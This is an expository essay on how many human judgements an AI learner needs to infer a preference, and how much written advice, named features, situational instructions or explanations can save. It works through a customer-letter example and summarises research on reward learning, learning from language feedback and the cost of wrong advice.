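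The figure of one bit per character also assumes that the learner already understands the text. If the learner cannot tell an apology from an excuse, the sentence "a reply must apologise" doesn't narrow its hypothesis class. A language model already has much of this understanding from its training on ordinary text. The 6,000 bits don't include that training, just as the two bits that pick a form of discounting don't include the list of three forms.

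## Can a preference be learned from judgements alone, or from advice alone?

Every count so far depends on the assumption that a person's answers show what she wants, apart from random mistakes. Her answers alone can't establish this. Suppose a learner only watches the member of staff write replies, without asking her anything, and she apologises in every one. Her replies would be the same whether she wants customers to get an apology and acts accordingly, wants them not to get one and always does the opposite of what she wants, or doesn't care and apologises out of habit.

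### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy (a way of behaving). The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only her policy and has to work out both R and p.

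For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and guessing one can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

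Observing the person further can't resolve the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they assume the learner already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. In other cases, more data usually does resolve an ambiguity. For instance, when a perfectly rational person's choices fit several reward functions, watching her in enough different environments narrows them to ones that differ only in scale, which doesn't affect her choices.

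Another common remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as the learner that favoured short lists did. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. They construct three explanations that fit any policy. In one, the person has no reward and the planner just follows the policy. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, she gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

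Each of these programs is only slightly longer than a program for the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because every correct explanation has to generate the policy. The three absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. The true one is probably longer, since it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a person's behaviour would have to include such differences. But Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that the true explanation is longer, and they call the claim a conjecture.

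Their argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses every reward before acting on it. Written as a program, the second pair needs only two extra negations. A few bits could still matter, because a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives 128 times the weight to an explanation that is seven bits shorter. But the difference in length depends on the programming language, and choosing a language in which "people pursue what they want" is short to write already assumes something about people.

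Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem persists when the measure includes the program's running time. Requiring the reward function alone to be simple fails because no reward function is simpler than one that is always zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the three explanations above but not mixtures of them.

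Looking inside a person's head might help identify their preferences. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she may be calling because the cards favour her. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may be calling because his confidence suggests he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her reward in the second case is exactly the negative of her reward in the first. Someone who could read her thought process might see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

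People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

### What asking adds

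Asking a person what she wants still requires an assumption about how her answers relate to her preferences. When she marks a reply "acceptable", the learner assumes that the mark reports her preference. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that no data show a reward function directly, so every method has to assume some link between the data and the reward function. RLHF assumes that people's labels reflect their underlying reward apart from Boltzmann noise, the kind of random error in the Bradley–Terry model.

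Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons alone also can't establish that a person tends to pick the reply she prefers. If we reverse the sign of every weight in the reward and suppose that she tends to pick the reply she likes less, every choice probability stays the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish this account from the usual one. One bit of advice, "she tends to pick what she prefers", is enough to distinguish them. The previous section's limit on how many judgements a bit can save doesn't apply here, because its proof relies on testing candidates against further judgements, and these two candidates assign the same probabilities to those judgements.

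The learner with the list of 100 features can detect reversed answers. A reply with every feature is acceptable whichever features a person requires, so someone who rejects it can't be reporting her preference correctly. The learner can infer this only because it was told the form of the rule, which is an assumption about the preference. It still couldn't detect someone who judges replies by a different list of features from the one she cares about.

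No learner, then, works from judgements alone. It also needs an assumption about the person, and in practice it matters how wrong that assumption can be. If the person makes random mistakes, the learner mostly just needs more judgements, but systematic mistakes are worse. If the member of staff gets tired and starts accepting long replies without reading them, further marks will only make the learner more confident that she likes length. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, so asking directly doesn't remove every bias. But it's much easier to accept that someone usually means what she says about a customer letter than to infer her whole reward function from her behaviour.

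### Learning from decisions made under uncertainty

A learner that makes an assumption of this kind can infer a person's preference quite precisely by watching their decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is having one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The preference to be learned is c, a number between 0 and 1.

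Suppose the doctor puts the probability of a heart attack at q. Treating then has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q, so treating is better when q is above c. A learner that has q for every patient can therefore infer c from the probability at which the doctor's decisions switch.

It can locate c to within ε only if it sees patients on both sides of the switch. Suppose that the share of patients whose q lies within ε above c is at least p_c × ε, and that the same is true below c. The chance that m random patients all miss one of these bands is at most (1 − p_c ε)ᵐ. Allowing for both bands gives

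m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If nine patients in ten are clear-cut and the probabilities for the rest are spread evenly, it takes 738 decisions. When every patient is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough, because a doctor who knows who is having a heart attack makes the same decisions whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

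Their result relies on two assumptions about the doctor. The first is that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out the reversed preference. The second is that she chooses the rule with the lowest expected cost. They relax the second assumption by letting her ignore some of the information, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate, as long as she makes the best possible use of what she considers. If the learner knows which information she uses, the formula stays the same, with the probability recalculated from that information. If the learner doesn't know, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε², and the proof needs a further condition on the set of rules she might be using.

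Laidlaw and Russell point out that even unlimited data can't identify c if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal. But the remaining uncertainty can be small. With evenly spread probabilities, a doctor who switches at t when her true preference is c has an extra expected loss of (t − c)²/2. Suppose the learner sees her switch at 0.3 and knows only that her extra loss is at most 0.005, roughly 5% of the best rule's expected loss. Her preference could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. More patients wouldn't narrow that range, but that range is far better than being unable to rule out any reward function.

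The learner also has to know the true probability for each patient, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rare in practice. They also assume that people minimise expected cost, but behavioural economists have found cases where people don't.

### Why correct advice is not enough by itself

Suppose the learner has the staff member's page of advice but no judgements. Even if the advice is all correct, the learner still has to apply it. According to the page, a reply must deal with the complaint before it offers a discount, but it is unclear whether "we have passed your complaint to the depot" deals with it. If ten phrases on the page each have two plausible readings, there are 1,024 versions of the rule, and finding the right one takes 199 judgements, as it did when the learner knew which ten features mattered. A reader who already knows how the firm treats its customers may need far fewer.

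The learner also can't tell from the page alone whether it is correct. Its author may have forgotten a requirement or written down a rule she doesn't follow. The most direct way to find out is to compare the page with her judgements.

### The cost of checking a finished preference

Suppose the learner has turned the page into a rule that gives an answer for every reply. It draws replies at random, and the member of staff judges each one without seeing the rule's answer. How many of her judgements in a row must match the rule's answers before the learner can claim, at 95% confidence, that the rule is wrong on fewer than 5% of replies?

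The earlier counting argument applies, with a single candidate. A rule that is wrong on at least 5% of replies agrees with her m times in a row with a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 0.05 when m reaches 59. (The figure of 60 in the previous section came from the slightly looser bound e^(−εm).) In general,

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

which is about 3/ε at 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Agreeing judgements needed |
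|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The number again doesn't depend on the rule's length. The check also assumes nothing about the form of the true preference, but the learner must choose the rule before drawing the replies.

If the author revises the page to fit the replies it didn't match, the new version needs a fresh check. To try up to ten drafts with at most a 5% chance that any bad draft passes, she needs 104 agreeing judgements for each draft.

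The 95% means that a bad rule has less than a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a passing rule is bad can be much higher. If nine in ten pages lead to rules that are wrong on 5% of replies and the rest lead to perfect rules, about 30% of the rules that pass will be bad.

Even a rule that is wrong on only 1% of replies has a 45% chance of failing the check by disagreeing with the member of staff at least once in 59 judgements. Allowing one disagreement reduces that chance to about 24%, but the check then needs 93 judgements to give the same guarantee.

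If the member of staff makes mistakes, the learner needs even more judgements. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, even a perfect rule has only a 0.2% chance of agreeing with her 59 times in a row. The learner then has to distinguish a perfect rule, which would disagree with her 10% of the time, from a rule that is wrong on 5% of replies, which would disagree with her 14% of the time. This takes about 700 judgements for at most a 5% chance of mistaking either rule for the other, and the learner has to know her error rate beforehand.

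Random checks are particularly poor at finding rare mistakes. If one letter in a thousand contains a legal threat, 59 random letters have only a 6% chance of including any. The firm can instead collect letters with legal threats and check 59 of those, which bounds the rule's error rate on that kind of letter. Doing this for twenty kinds of letter, with 95% confidence in all twenty results together, takes 2,340 judgements and requires someone to think of the twenty kinds.

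A learner that can compose its own cases and knows that the true preference is a list of requirements can check a list of ten required features with the eleven examples a teacher would use. The answers either confirm the list exactly or show that it's wrong. The random check needs more judgements partly because it doesn't rely on knowing the form of the rule.

### How much people and systems have to communicate

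A firm's preferences may involve many people and many separate aims. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication N agents, some people and some AI systems, need to agree about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, any two agents' expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and don't try to mislead one another, and argues that real cases can therefore only be harder.

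Nayebi proves a general lower bound: in the worst case, with N agents and M objectives, any method of communication needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. The proof uses a difficult example in which every agent privately holds a random number for each objective, and the objective's value is proportional to the sum of these numbers. Two agents can agree on the sum only if each learns roughly what the other holds, so each must send at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 3.25 bits. Nayebi then multiplies by the number of pairs of agents, which grows with N², and by the number of objectives.

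Multiplying by the number of pairs counts the same information several times. Suppose 100 agents have to agree on one objective. Ninety-nine of them send their numbers, rounded to 10 bits, to a coordinator, who adds its own and sends each of them the 17-bit total. All 100 then agree to within 0.05 after exchanging 2,673 bits, whereas 3.25 bits for each of the 4,950 pairs would come to about 16,000. The number of bits this method needs grows only slightly faster than N, so the example can't support a bound that grows with N². Each agent still has to send its own number for each objective, which supports a bound proportional to M × N × log(1/ε).

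The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), adds a larger bound for agents that change their beliefs gradually and first settle on a common starting point. This bound also grows with the number of possible states, which can be enormous. For agents that learn about one another by sampling, Nayebi shows that the number of samples needed can grow in inverse proportion to the difference between their starting beliefs. This resembles the effort needed to find rare errors in the table above. Nayebi similarly recommends that developers agree on a small set of values and concentrate their checks on the situations that matter most for safety.

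None of this rules out a short written specification. At 3.25 bits per objective, the 6,000 bits in a thousand-word document could cover about 1,850 unrelated objectives, if the author wasted none on wording. The private numbers in Nayebi's example are as hard to communicate as possible, because knowing one doesn't help a reader guess the others. By contrast, a reader who learns that a firm puts honesty before sales can guess how it would want many letters answered. A page would be too short if people had many thousands of unrelated preferences that the reader couldn't guess, but Nayebi's theorems don't show that they do.

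Two agents can also agree, in Nayebi's sense, on an incorrect preference. If they start with the same mistaken belief about what customers want, they agree before either sends a message, and only judgements from outside the pair could reveal the mistake.

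## Which kinds of advice save most for an hour of human work?

The staff member who writes a page of advice could spend that time marking replies instead. At 30 seconds a reply, she makes 120 judgements an hour, so an hour of writing saves her time only if it replaces more than 120 judgements. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of advice she writes.

| Kind of advice | Example | Effect on the hypothesis class | When it saves most |
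|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes candidates | "Never promise a delivery date" | Removes every candidate that allows such promises | Random cases would rarely reveal the rule |
| Names the relevant features | "Only these ten things matter" | Removes every candidate that depends on anything else | Few features matter out of very many |
| Covers a situation | "If the customer threatens to sue, pass the letter to the lawyers" | Settles those cases and leaves the rest open | The situation is common, or too costly to learn by trial |
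| Explains a judgement | "Unacceptable, because it doesn't apologise" | Removes every candidate that conflicts with the reason | A bare "no" could have many reasons |

In *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models*, Odom and Natarajan (2018) treat several kinds of advice as constraints that each apply to a subset of possible cases. For example, people whose relatives have a high risk of a disease are more likely to have a high risk themselves. This advice covers everyone with such relatives, whereas a judgement covers one person.

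### Rules that exclude candidates

A correct rule that halves the hypothesis class saves about 14 judgements on random cases at ε = 0.05, or seven minutes of marking. At ε = 0.01 it saves 69, or about 35 minutes. Such a rule therefore saves her time overall only if writing it takes less time than the marking it replaces.

Rules about rare events save much more work. If one draft in a thousand promises a delivery date, she would have to mark 2,995 random drafts, which would take about 25 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such promise. She could write a rule about these promises in one sentence.

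Many rules are less clear-cut than this, and a learner may be able to satisfy them only approximately. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory that allows for this. In the paper, an explanation describes how a candidate reaches its answer on a case, such as how strongly each feature affects the answer. A person constrains the explanation, for example by requiring that one feature count for more than another.

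A penalty φ(h, x) measures how badly candidate h breaks the constraint on case x, and it is zero if h satisfies the constraint. The learner has n judged cases and k other cases on which it can compute the penalty but has no judgement. Among the candidates whose average penalty on the k cases is at most τ, it picks the one with the fewest errors on the n judged cases. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

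err(h) ≤ err(h\*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

Here H′ is the restricted class of all candidates whose average penalty over all cases is at most τ + u. The margin u allows for the error from measuring the penalty on only k cases. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidates in a class can fit random coin tosses on n cases. It replaces the ln|H| of the earlier formulas. The comparison candidate h\* is the best one whose average penalty is at most τ − u.

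The bound without advice has almost the same form, but it uses the complexity of the whole class and the error of the best candidate in it. Advice helps by making H′ smaller than the whole class, but it hurts if the constraint excludes the good candidates, because err(h\*) then rises. The theorem assumes that both sets of cases come independently and at random from the same stream. It doesn't assume that any candidate is perfect or that the best one satisfies the constraint. The advice is useful only if a candidate that satisfies the constraint on k cases is likely to satisfy it on new ones, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed for arbitrary constraints.

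One analysis calculates how much a rough set of weights would help when the reward is a weighted sum of features. It keeps only candidates whose weights point within an angle τ of the rough set, and it assumes the cases are spread evenly over a sphere. With many features, this restriction multiplies the complexity of the candidate set by about sin τ. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the complexity falls to a tenth. The complexity term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements, so a hundredth as many judgements would bring it to the same size as without the rough weights.

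This advice appears to save a great deal of feedback, but it also contains a great deal of information. Specifying a direction that precisely in 1,000 dimensions takes more than 3,300 bits, calculated from the area of a spherical cap. Nobody is likely to write that down in an hour, although another model trained on a related task might supply it.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested advice that takes much less work to produce, on two sets of online comments, from YouTube and Yelp. The advice came from a single rule of thumb of the sort an expert can write in a minute, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a favourable review. The rule was imperfect and concerned only two features. Their method applied it to 150 cases, also used 500 unlabelled ones, and was more accurate than the alternatives for most amounts of labelled data. Once someone has written such a rule, a program can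 apply it to any number of cases without further human work.

### Naming the features that matter

Suppose that s of d features matter. A learner that knows which ones they are needs a number of judgements that grows with s alone. A learner that accepts any list of features consistent with the judgements needs a number that grows with d. A learner that prefers short lists falls in between. There are at most (ed/s)ˢ lists of exactly s features, where e is about 2.718, and the logarithm of that bound is s(ln(d/s) + 1), so the number of judgements this learner needs grows with s log(d/s).

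For ten relevant features, ε = δ = 0.05 and no wrong answers, the formulas give these numbers of judgements:

| Features in all | Any list that fits | Shortest list that fits | Told which ten matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,447 | 672 | 199 |
| 10,000 | 138,690 | 1,600 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | about 13.9 million | 2,521 | 199 |

Compared with a learner that accepts any list, naming the features saves a number of judgements that grows in proportion to d, the number of features. The saving grows only with the logarithm of d if the learner already prefers short lists. With a million features, the advice saves 13.9 million judgements in the first case and 2,322, or about 19 hours of marking, in the second. The smaller figure ignores the computing time needed to find the shortest list.

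Researchers ran timed tests of this kind of advice well before language models could use it. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) had people label words instead of documents. Their example is sorting messages about baseball from messages about hockey, where "puck" strongly indicates hockey even before anyone has labelled a message. Their method trains a classifier on unlabelled documents so that its predictions agree with such associations.

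On one task, separating texts about IBM from texts about the Mac, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. Labelling words therefore saved more than tenfold in time on that task. But single words indicate a text's topic unusually well, and each label showed which topic a word indicated, not just that the word was relevant. For a preference about tone, there may be no word that is as clear a sign as "puck" is of a text about hockey.

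With a language model, people may not need to list the features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug while respecting wishes such as "Stay away from the laptop". Nineteen numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the arm, the laptop, the table and the person. A language model reads the instruction and marks which numbers matter. During training, the method randomly alters each of the other numbers and penalises the learned reward if it changes in response. The penalty works much like φ in the theory above, with the language model writing the constraint.

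In simulation, a method that fed the user's instructions to the reward model as ordinary input needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that used them to identify which numbers were relevant. Both methods used the same instructions, so the saving took no extra human time. When an instruction was clear, the language model marked every relevant number. About a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant, but that is a safer error than missing relevant ones.

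Hwang and colleagues then had two experts guide a real robot arm by hand to collect 1,200 demonstrations. The gap between the best available path and the path selected using their learned reward was 45% smaller than with the comparison method. The task was still small, with preferences built from five features, and the team didn't record how long the experts took.

### Telling the learner what to do in a situation

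When a person names features, the learner still has to work out what to do about them. The person can instead give an instruction for the case at hand, which is easy to follow but may not help in the next one.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms, whose value depended on features such as colour and spots. A guide could give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). The guide saw the first patch the tourist would visit and knew how many unseen patches the tourist would visit next (zero, one or three).

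In simulations, instructions earned more when the tourist had only one choice to make, and descriptions earned more when there were several. The 99 participants, who gave 2,772 pieces of advice, mostly favoured instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for the rest.

Sumers and colleagues then gave each piece of advice to a learner that went on to learn from its own rewards. They measured regret, the reward it lost over 25 choices compared with choosing the best mushroom each time. Average regret was 12.14 without advice and 10.23 when the learner took the advice literally. It fell to 9.42, again with no extra human time, when the learner also considered why the guide had chosen that advice, based on how many patches lay ahead. For example, an instruction from a guide who is thinking about one patch is weak evidence about mushrooms in general.

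An earlier experiment had suggested the same conclusion. *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) added advice to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from demonstrations. Experts could say which actions were better in a given state, or which states were better than others. The method then looked for a reward that fitted both the demonstrations and this advice as well as possible.

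They tested it in four simulated worlds. In the smallest, an agent had to cross a grid of 25 squares without falling into a pit. With demonstrations alone, it never reached the goal more than half the time, however many it saw. When it was also told two facts about which squares were better, it reached the goal nearly every time after few demonstrations. Eight statements about which moves to avoid also helped, but less. Statements about states helped more than statements about actions in three of the four worlds. In the fourth, a motorway simulation with 400 states, 37 statements about actions helped more than two about states.

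These counts don't convert neatly into hours. Kunapuli and colleagues didn't time anyone giving advice, and they point out that one statement about states can name a large set of them, so "two statements" may take a good deal of work to write.

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring human effort. Its agents first learn to follow advice such as "head for this point". A coach then uses that advice to steer them through a new task, and they learn to repeat the behaviour without the coach. The experiments count each piece of supervision as one "advice unit", whether it is a direction, a score or one step of a demonstration.

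In a set of simple mazes, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as learning from scores. These totals include the units used to first teach the agents to follow advice. The savings made up for that initial teaching once there were four new mazes to learn. The best advice gave a point to aim for, which could guide an agent for many steps. Advice on every step took about as many units as a demonstration.

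Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of supervision take different amounts of human effort, and most of their coaches were programs. They therefore ran small trials in which people had 30 minutes to teach an agent. In a grid world of doors and keys, people who gave advice did slightly worse on average than people who gave demonstrations. Only about three people took part in each condition, and demonstrations had also been competitive there in the automated tests. So the trials don't contradict the eightfold saving in the mazes, but they don't show that it holds for human time either. The coached agents also sometimes stopped improving early. In the two smallest of three mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, agents that learned from scores reached near-perfect results after a million units, while coached agents levelled off lower.

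### Judging only the cases that the advice leaves open

Advice about a situation saves little if the member of staff goes on marking replies to which it already applies. Suppose her instructions correctly settle a share c of all replies. Any remaining error then lies in the other 1 − c. A candidate that is wrong on more than ε of all replies is wrong on more than ε/(1 − c) of those, so each random reply from the unsettled part is more likely to expose it. The counting argument gives

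m ≥ (1 − c)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 100 features, instructions that settle half of all replies cut the number of judgements needed from 1,447 to 724, which saves six hours. Instructions that settle nine-tenths cut it to 145. But she gets this saving only if she marks replies that the instructions leave unsettled. If she marks random replies from the whole stream, the guarantee still takes 1,447 judgements, unless the instructions also give information about the other replies. She also needs about 59 judgements, at the usual tolerances, to check the instructions themselves.

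Experiments by Kunapuli and colleagues also support this division of labour, by adding advice where demonstrations left gaps. A good demonstrator avoids disasters, so the learner never sees what to do when one is close. In the pit world and the motorway simulation, the researchers gave advice only for states that the demonstrations never reached. Agents with this advice did much better there than agents without it, which had to guess. In another test, the researchers deleted a tenth of the states from the advice, and the learner could use good demonstrations to recover some of what was missing.

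### Explaining a judgement

A learner whose reply is marked "unacceptable" knows that something is wrong with it, and can learn what from a few more words. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study how much those words can save. In their setting, a learner makes a series of attempts and receives verbal feedback on each one, but never sees the reward it earned.

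The analysis depends on three assumptions. First, the learner has a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and it can work out the reward each hypothesis implies for any attempt. Second, it can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback, expressed as a loss between 0 and 1. Third, the feedback is unbiased, meaning the true hypothesis has the lowest expected loss even if individual comments are noisy.

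The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult a problem is. It is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which every attempt is informative. An attempt is informative if two hypotheses that both fit the feedback on all earlier attempts can still differ by more than ε in the reward they predict for it. Good feedback leaves few such disagreements, so the series is short.

One of their examples is a problem with a hidden solution of L steps and a set S of options for each step. The right-hand column below shows the worst case for five steps with ten options each.

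| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Order of the dimension | Most wrong attempts, 5 steps of 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | \|S\|ᴸ | 99,999 |
| The position of the first mistake | \|S\| × L | 45 |
| The correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

Stating the position of the first mistake takes fewer than three bits, yet it reduces the worst case from 99,999 wrong attempts to 45 because the learner can solve one step at a time instead of guessing all five together. The earlier limit on how much a bit can save doesn't apply here, because this learner chooses its attempts.

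The main theorem concerns an algorithm called HELiX. It discards hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly, then makes the attempt that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis left. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on a best attempt, it makes that one. Over T attempts, its total regret grows no faster than

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √D,

ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. D is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. The average regret per attempt therefore falls with the fourth root of T, so halving it can take sixteen times as many attempts. With a more regular loss, such as a squared error, four times as many are enough.

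Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, verbal feedback is never harder to learn from than scores, as long as the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. An encouraging comment that fits good and bad replies equally well doesn't meet that condition. The dimension can also overstate the difficulty, because it can be infinite for a trivial problem in which the feedback gives the best answer but reveals nothing else about the rewards.

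Checking hypotheses against feedback is hard in practice. The experiments used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose several hypotheses and score possible moves under each. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than asking the same model to reason once and move. How a learner uses an explanation can therefore matter as much as whether it gets one. More recently, *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) introduced a method that tests each constraint extracted from feedback before adopting it. In a film recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts and 86% within 60, compared with 42% and 48% for the best prompting methods.

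The customer letters illustrate how many hours explanations might save. Suppose ten of the 100 features are required, and the staff member explains a rejection by naming one required feature that the reply lacks. The learner starts with an empty list of requirements. Whenever she rejects a reply that the learner would have accepted, the learner asks why and adds the feature she names, which can happen at most ten times. As long as the learner is wrong on more than 5% of replies, each random reply has more than a 5% chance of adding a feature. At that rate, the chance of fewer than ten additions in 311 replies is under 5%.

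So 311 judgements and at most ten short explanations are enough, compared with 672 judgements for the learner that prefers short lists. The number of judgements stays at 311 even with a million features, and this learner doesn't have to do a difficult search. The person giving the judgements also doesn't have to think of all ten requirements in advance, because reading the replies reminds her of them.

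### When the writing pays for itself

Naming the ten relevant features saves 473 judgements, or 3.9 hours at 30 seconds each. If the list takes her six hours to write, because she has to consult colleagues and argue about what belongs on it, the firm loses about two hours on a single task. If the same ten features also matter for a second task of the same size, the firm saves nearly two hours overall, and after ten such tasks it has saved 33 hours. The list can be reused only if the features stay the same, though each task may require a different selection from them.

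The time that a judgement takes matters just as much:

| Situation | Judgements saved by the list | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds a judgement | 473 | 39 minutes |
| 30 seconds a judgement | 473 | 3.9 hours |
| 10 minutes a judgement | 473 | 79 hours |
| 30 seconds, one answer in ten wrong | 1,183 | 9.9 hours |
| 30 seconds, learner chooses the cases | 71 | 36 minutes |

(The row with wrong answers compares the list with a learner that considers only lists of up to ten features.) A list that takes an hour to write is well worth the time if experts need ten minutes to judge each case. It's not worth it for a single task if people can judge cases at a glance, or if the learner can compose its own questions and get reliable answers.

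On a single task, ten explanations at 30 seconds each take five minutes and save 361 judgements, or three hours. Writing the list beforehand saves more judgements, but it saves more time overall only if she can finish it in about an hour. The list becomes more worthwhile if the firm has many similar tasks, because she writes it once but would have to give new explanations for each task, unless the learner carries over what it learned from the old ones.

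## What happens when the advice is wrong?

Suppose the staff member lists ten relevant features but leaves out an eleventh, the customer's reference number, which every acceptable reply must include. The number is missing from 8% of replies, independently of the other features, and half of all replies meet the other requirements. How much harm the omission does depends on whether the learner treats the list as a hard limit or as a starting point that the staff member's judgements can overrule.

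### The list as a hard limit

A learner that follows the list considers only the 1,024 sets that its ten features can form. The best of these contains all the other requirements, so it accepts every reply that meets them, with or without a reference number. It is therefore wrong on 0.5 × 0.08, or 4%, of replies. No other set does better, because none of the ten features helps predict whether the number is there. Further judgements bring the learner closer to this set but can't reduce its error below 4%.

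If the firm tolerates errors on 5% of replies, the omission does no lasting harm. If it tolerates only 1%, the learner with the advice never reaches that error rate, however many replies she marks, whereas a learner without advice reaches it after 7,232 judgements.

Even with a tolerance of 5%, the omission means the learner needs more judgements. It uses up four-fifths of the tolerance, so the learner has to come within one percentage point of its best candidate. Because the learner can't consider the reference number, 8% of otherwise good replies seem to be judged wrongly, and the omission acts like noise. With an error rate of 8% and a tolerance of 1%, the earlier formula for noisy answers gives about 2,170 judgements, more than the 1,447 that are enough with no advice.

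If the staff member never makes a mistake, the learner will find out that the advice is wrong. Every set in its class errs on at least 4% of replies, so after 249 judgements there is a 95% chance that none of them fits all her answers. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, the learner needs about 1,100 judgements, even if it knows her error rate, because it has to distinguish the 13.2% of her answers that the best set in the class contradicts from the 10% that the true set would contradict.

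A learner that composes its own questions may never discover that the advice is wrong. It tests only the ten listed features, so every reply it asks about contains a reference number and no answer can contradict the list. The learner can check the list with one more question, by removing all ninety unlisted features at once and asking whether the reply is still acceptable. If it is, the list is complete. Otherwise, repeated halving finds the missing feature in at most seven questions, and one more confirms that nothing else is missing. The total is at most 19 questions, compared with 100 for testing every feature separately, provided that someone can write a sensible reply with only ten features.

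### The list as a starting point

The learner can instead encode the advice in a prior. Suppose it divides half its prior weight equally among the 1,024 advised sets and the other half equally among all 2¹⁰⁰ sets. It then picks the set with the most weight among those that fit all her judgements. This means it picks an advised set unless her judgements rule them all out.

By the Occam bound, this learner needs 213 judgements if the advice is right, compared with 199 for a learner that always follows the advice. If the advice is wrong, it needs 1,461, compared with 1,447 for a learner without advice. Protection against wrong advice therefore adds about 14 judgements, or about seven minutes of marking. This is because halving a candidate's weight adds (ln 2)/ε judgements, however many features there are.

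The learner can also trust the advice far more than this and still recover:

| Weight on the advised sets | Judgements if the advice is right | Judgements if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 213 | 1,461 |
| 90% | 201 | 1,493 |
| 99% | 199 | 1,539 |
| 99.9999% | 199 | 1,723 |
| 100% | 199 | No guarantee |

A learner that gives million-to-one odds in favour of the advice needs 276 extra judgements to recover if the advice is wrong. The learner can recover unless it was completely certain that the advice was right.

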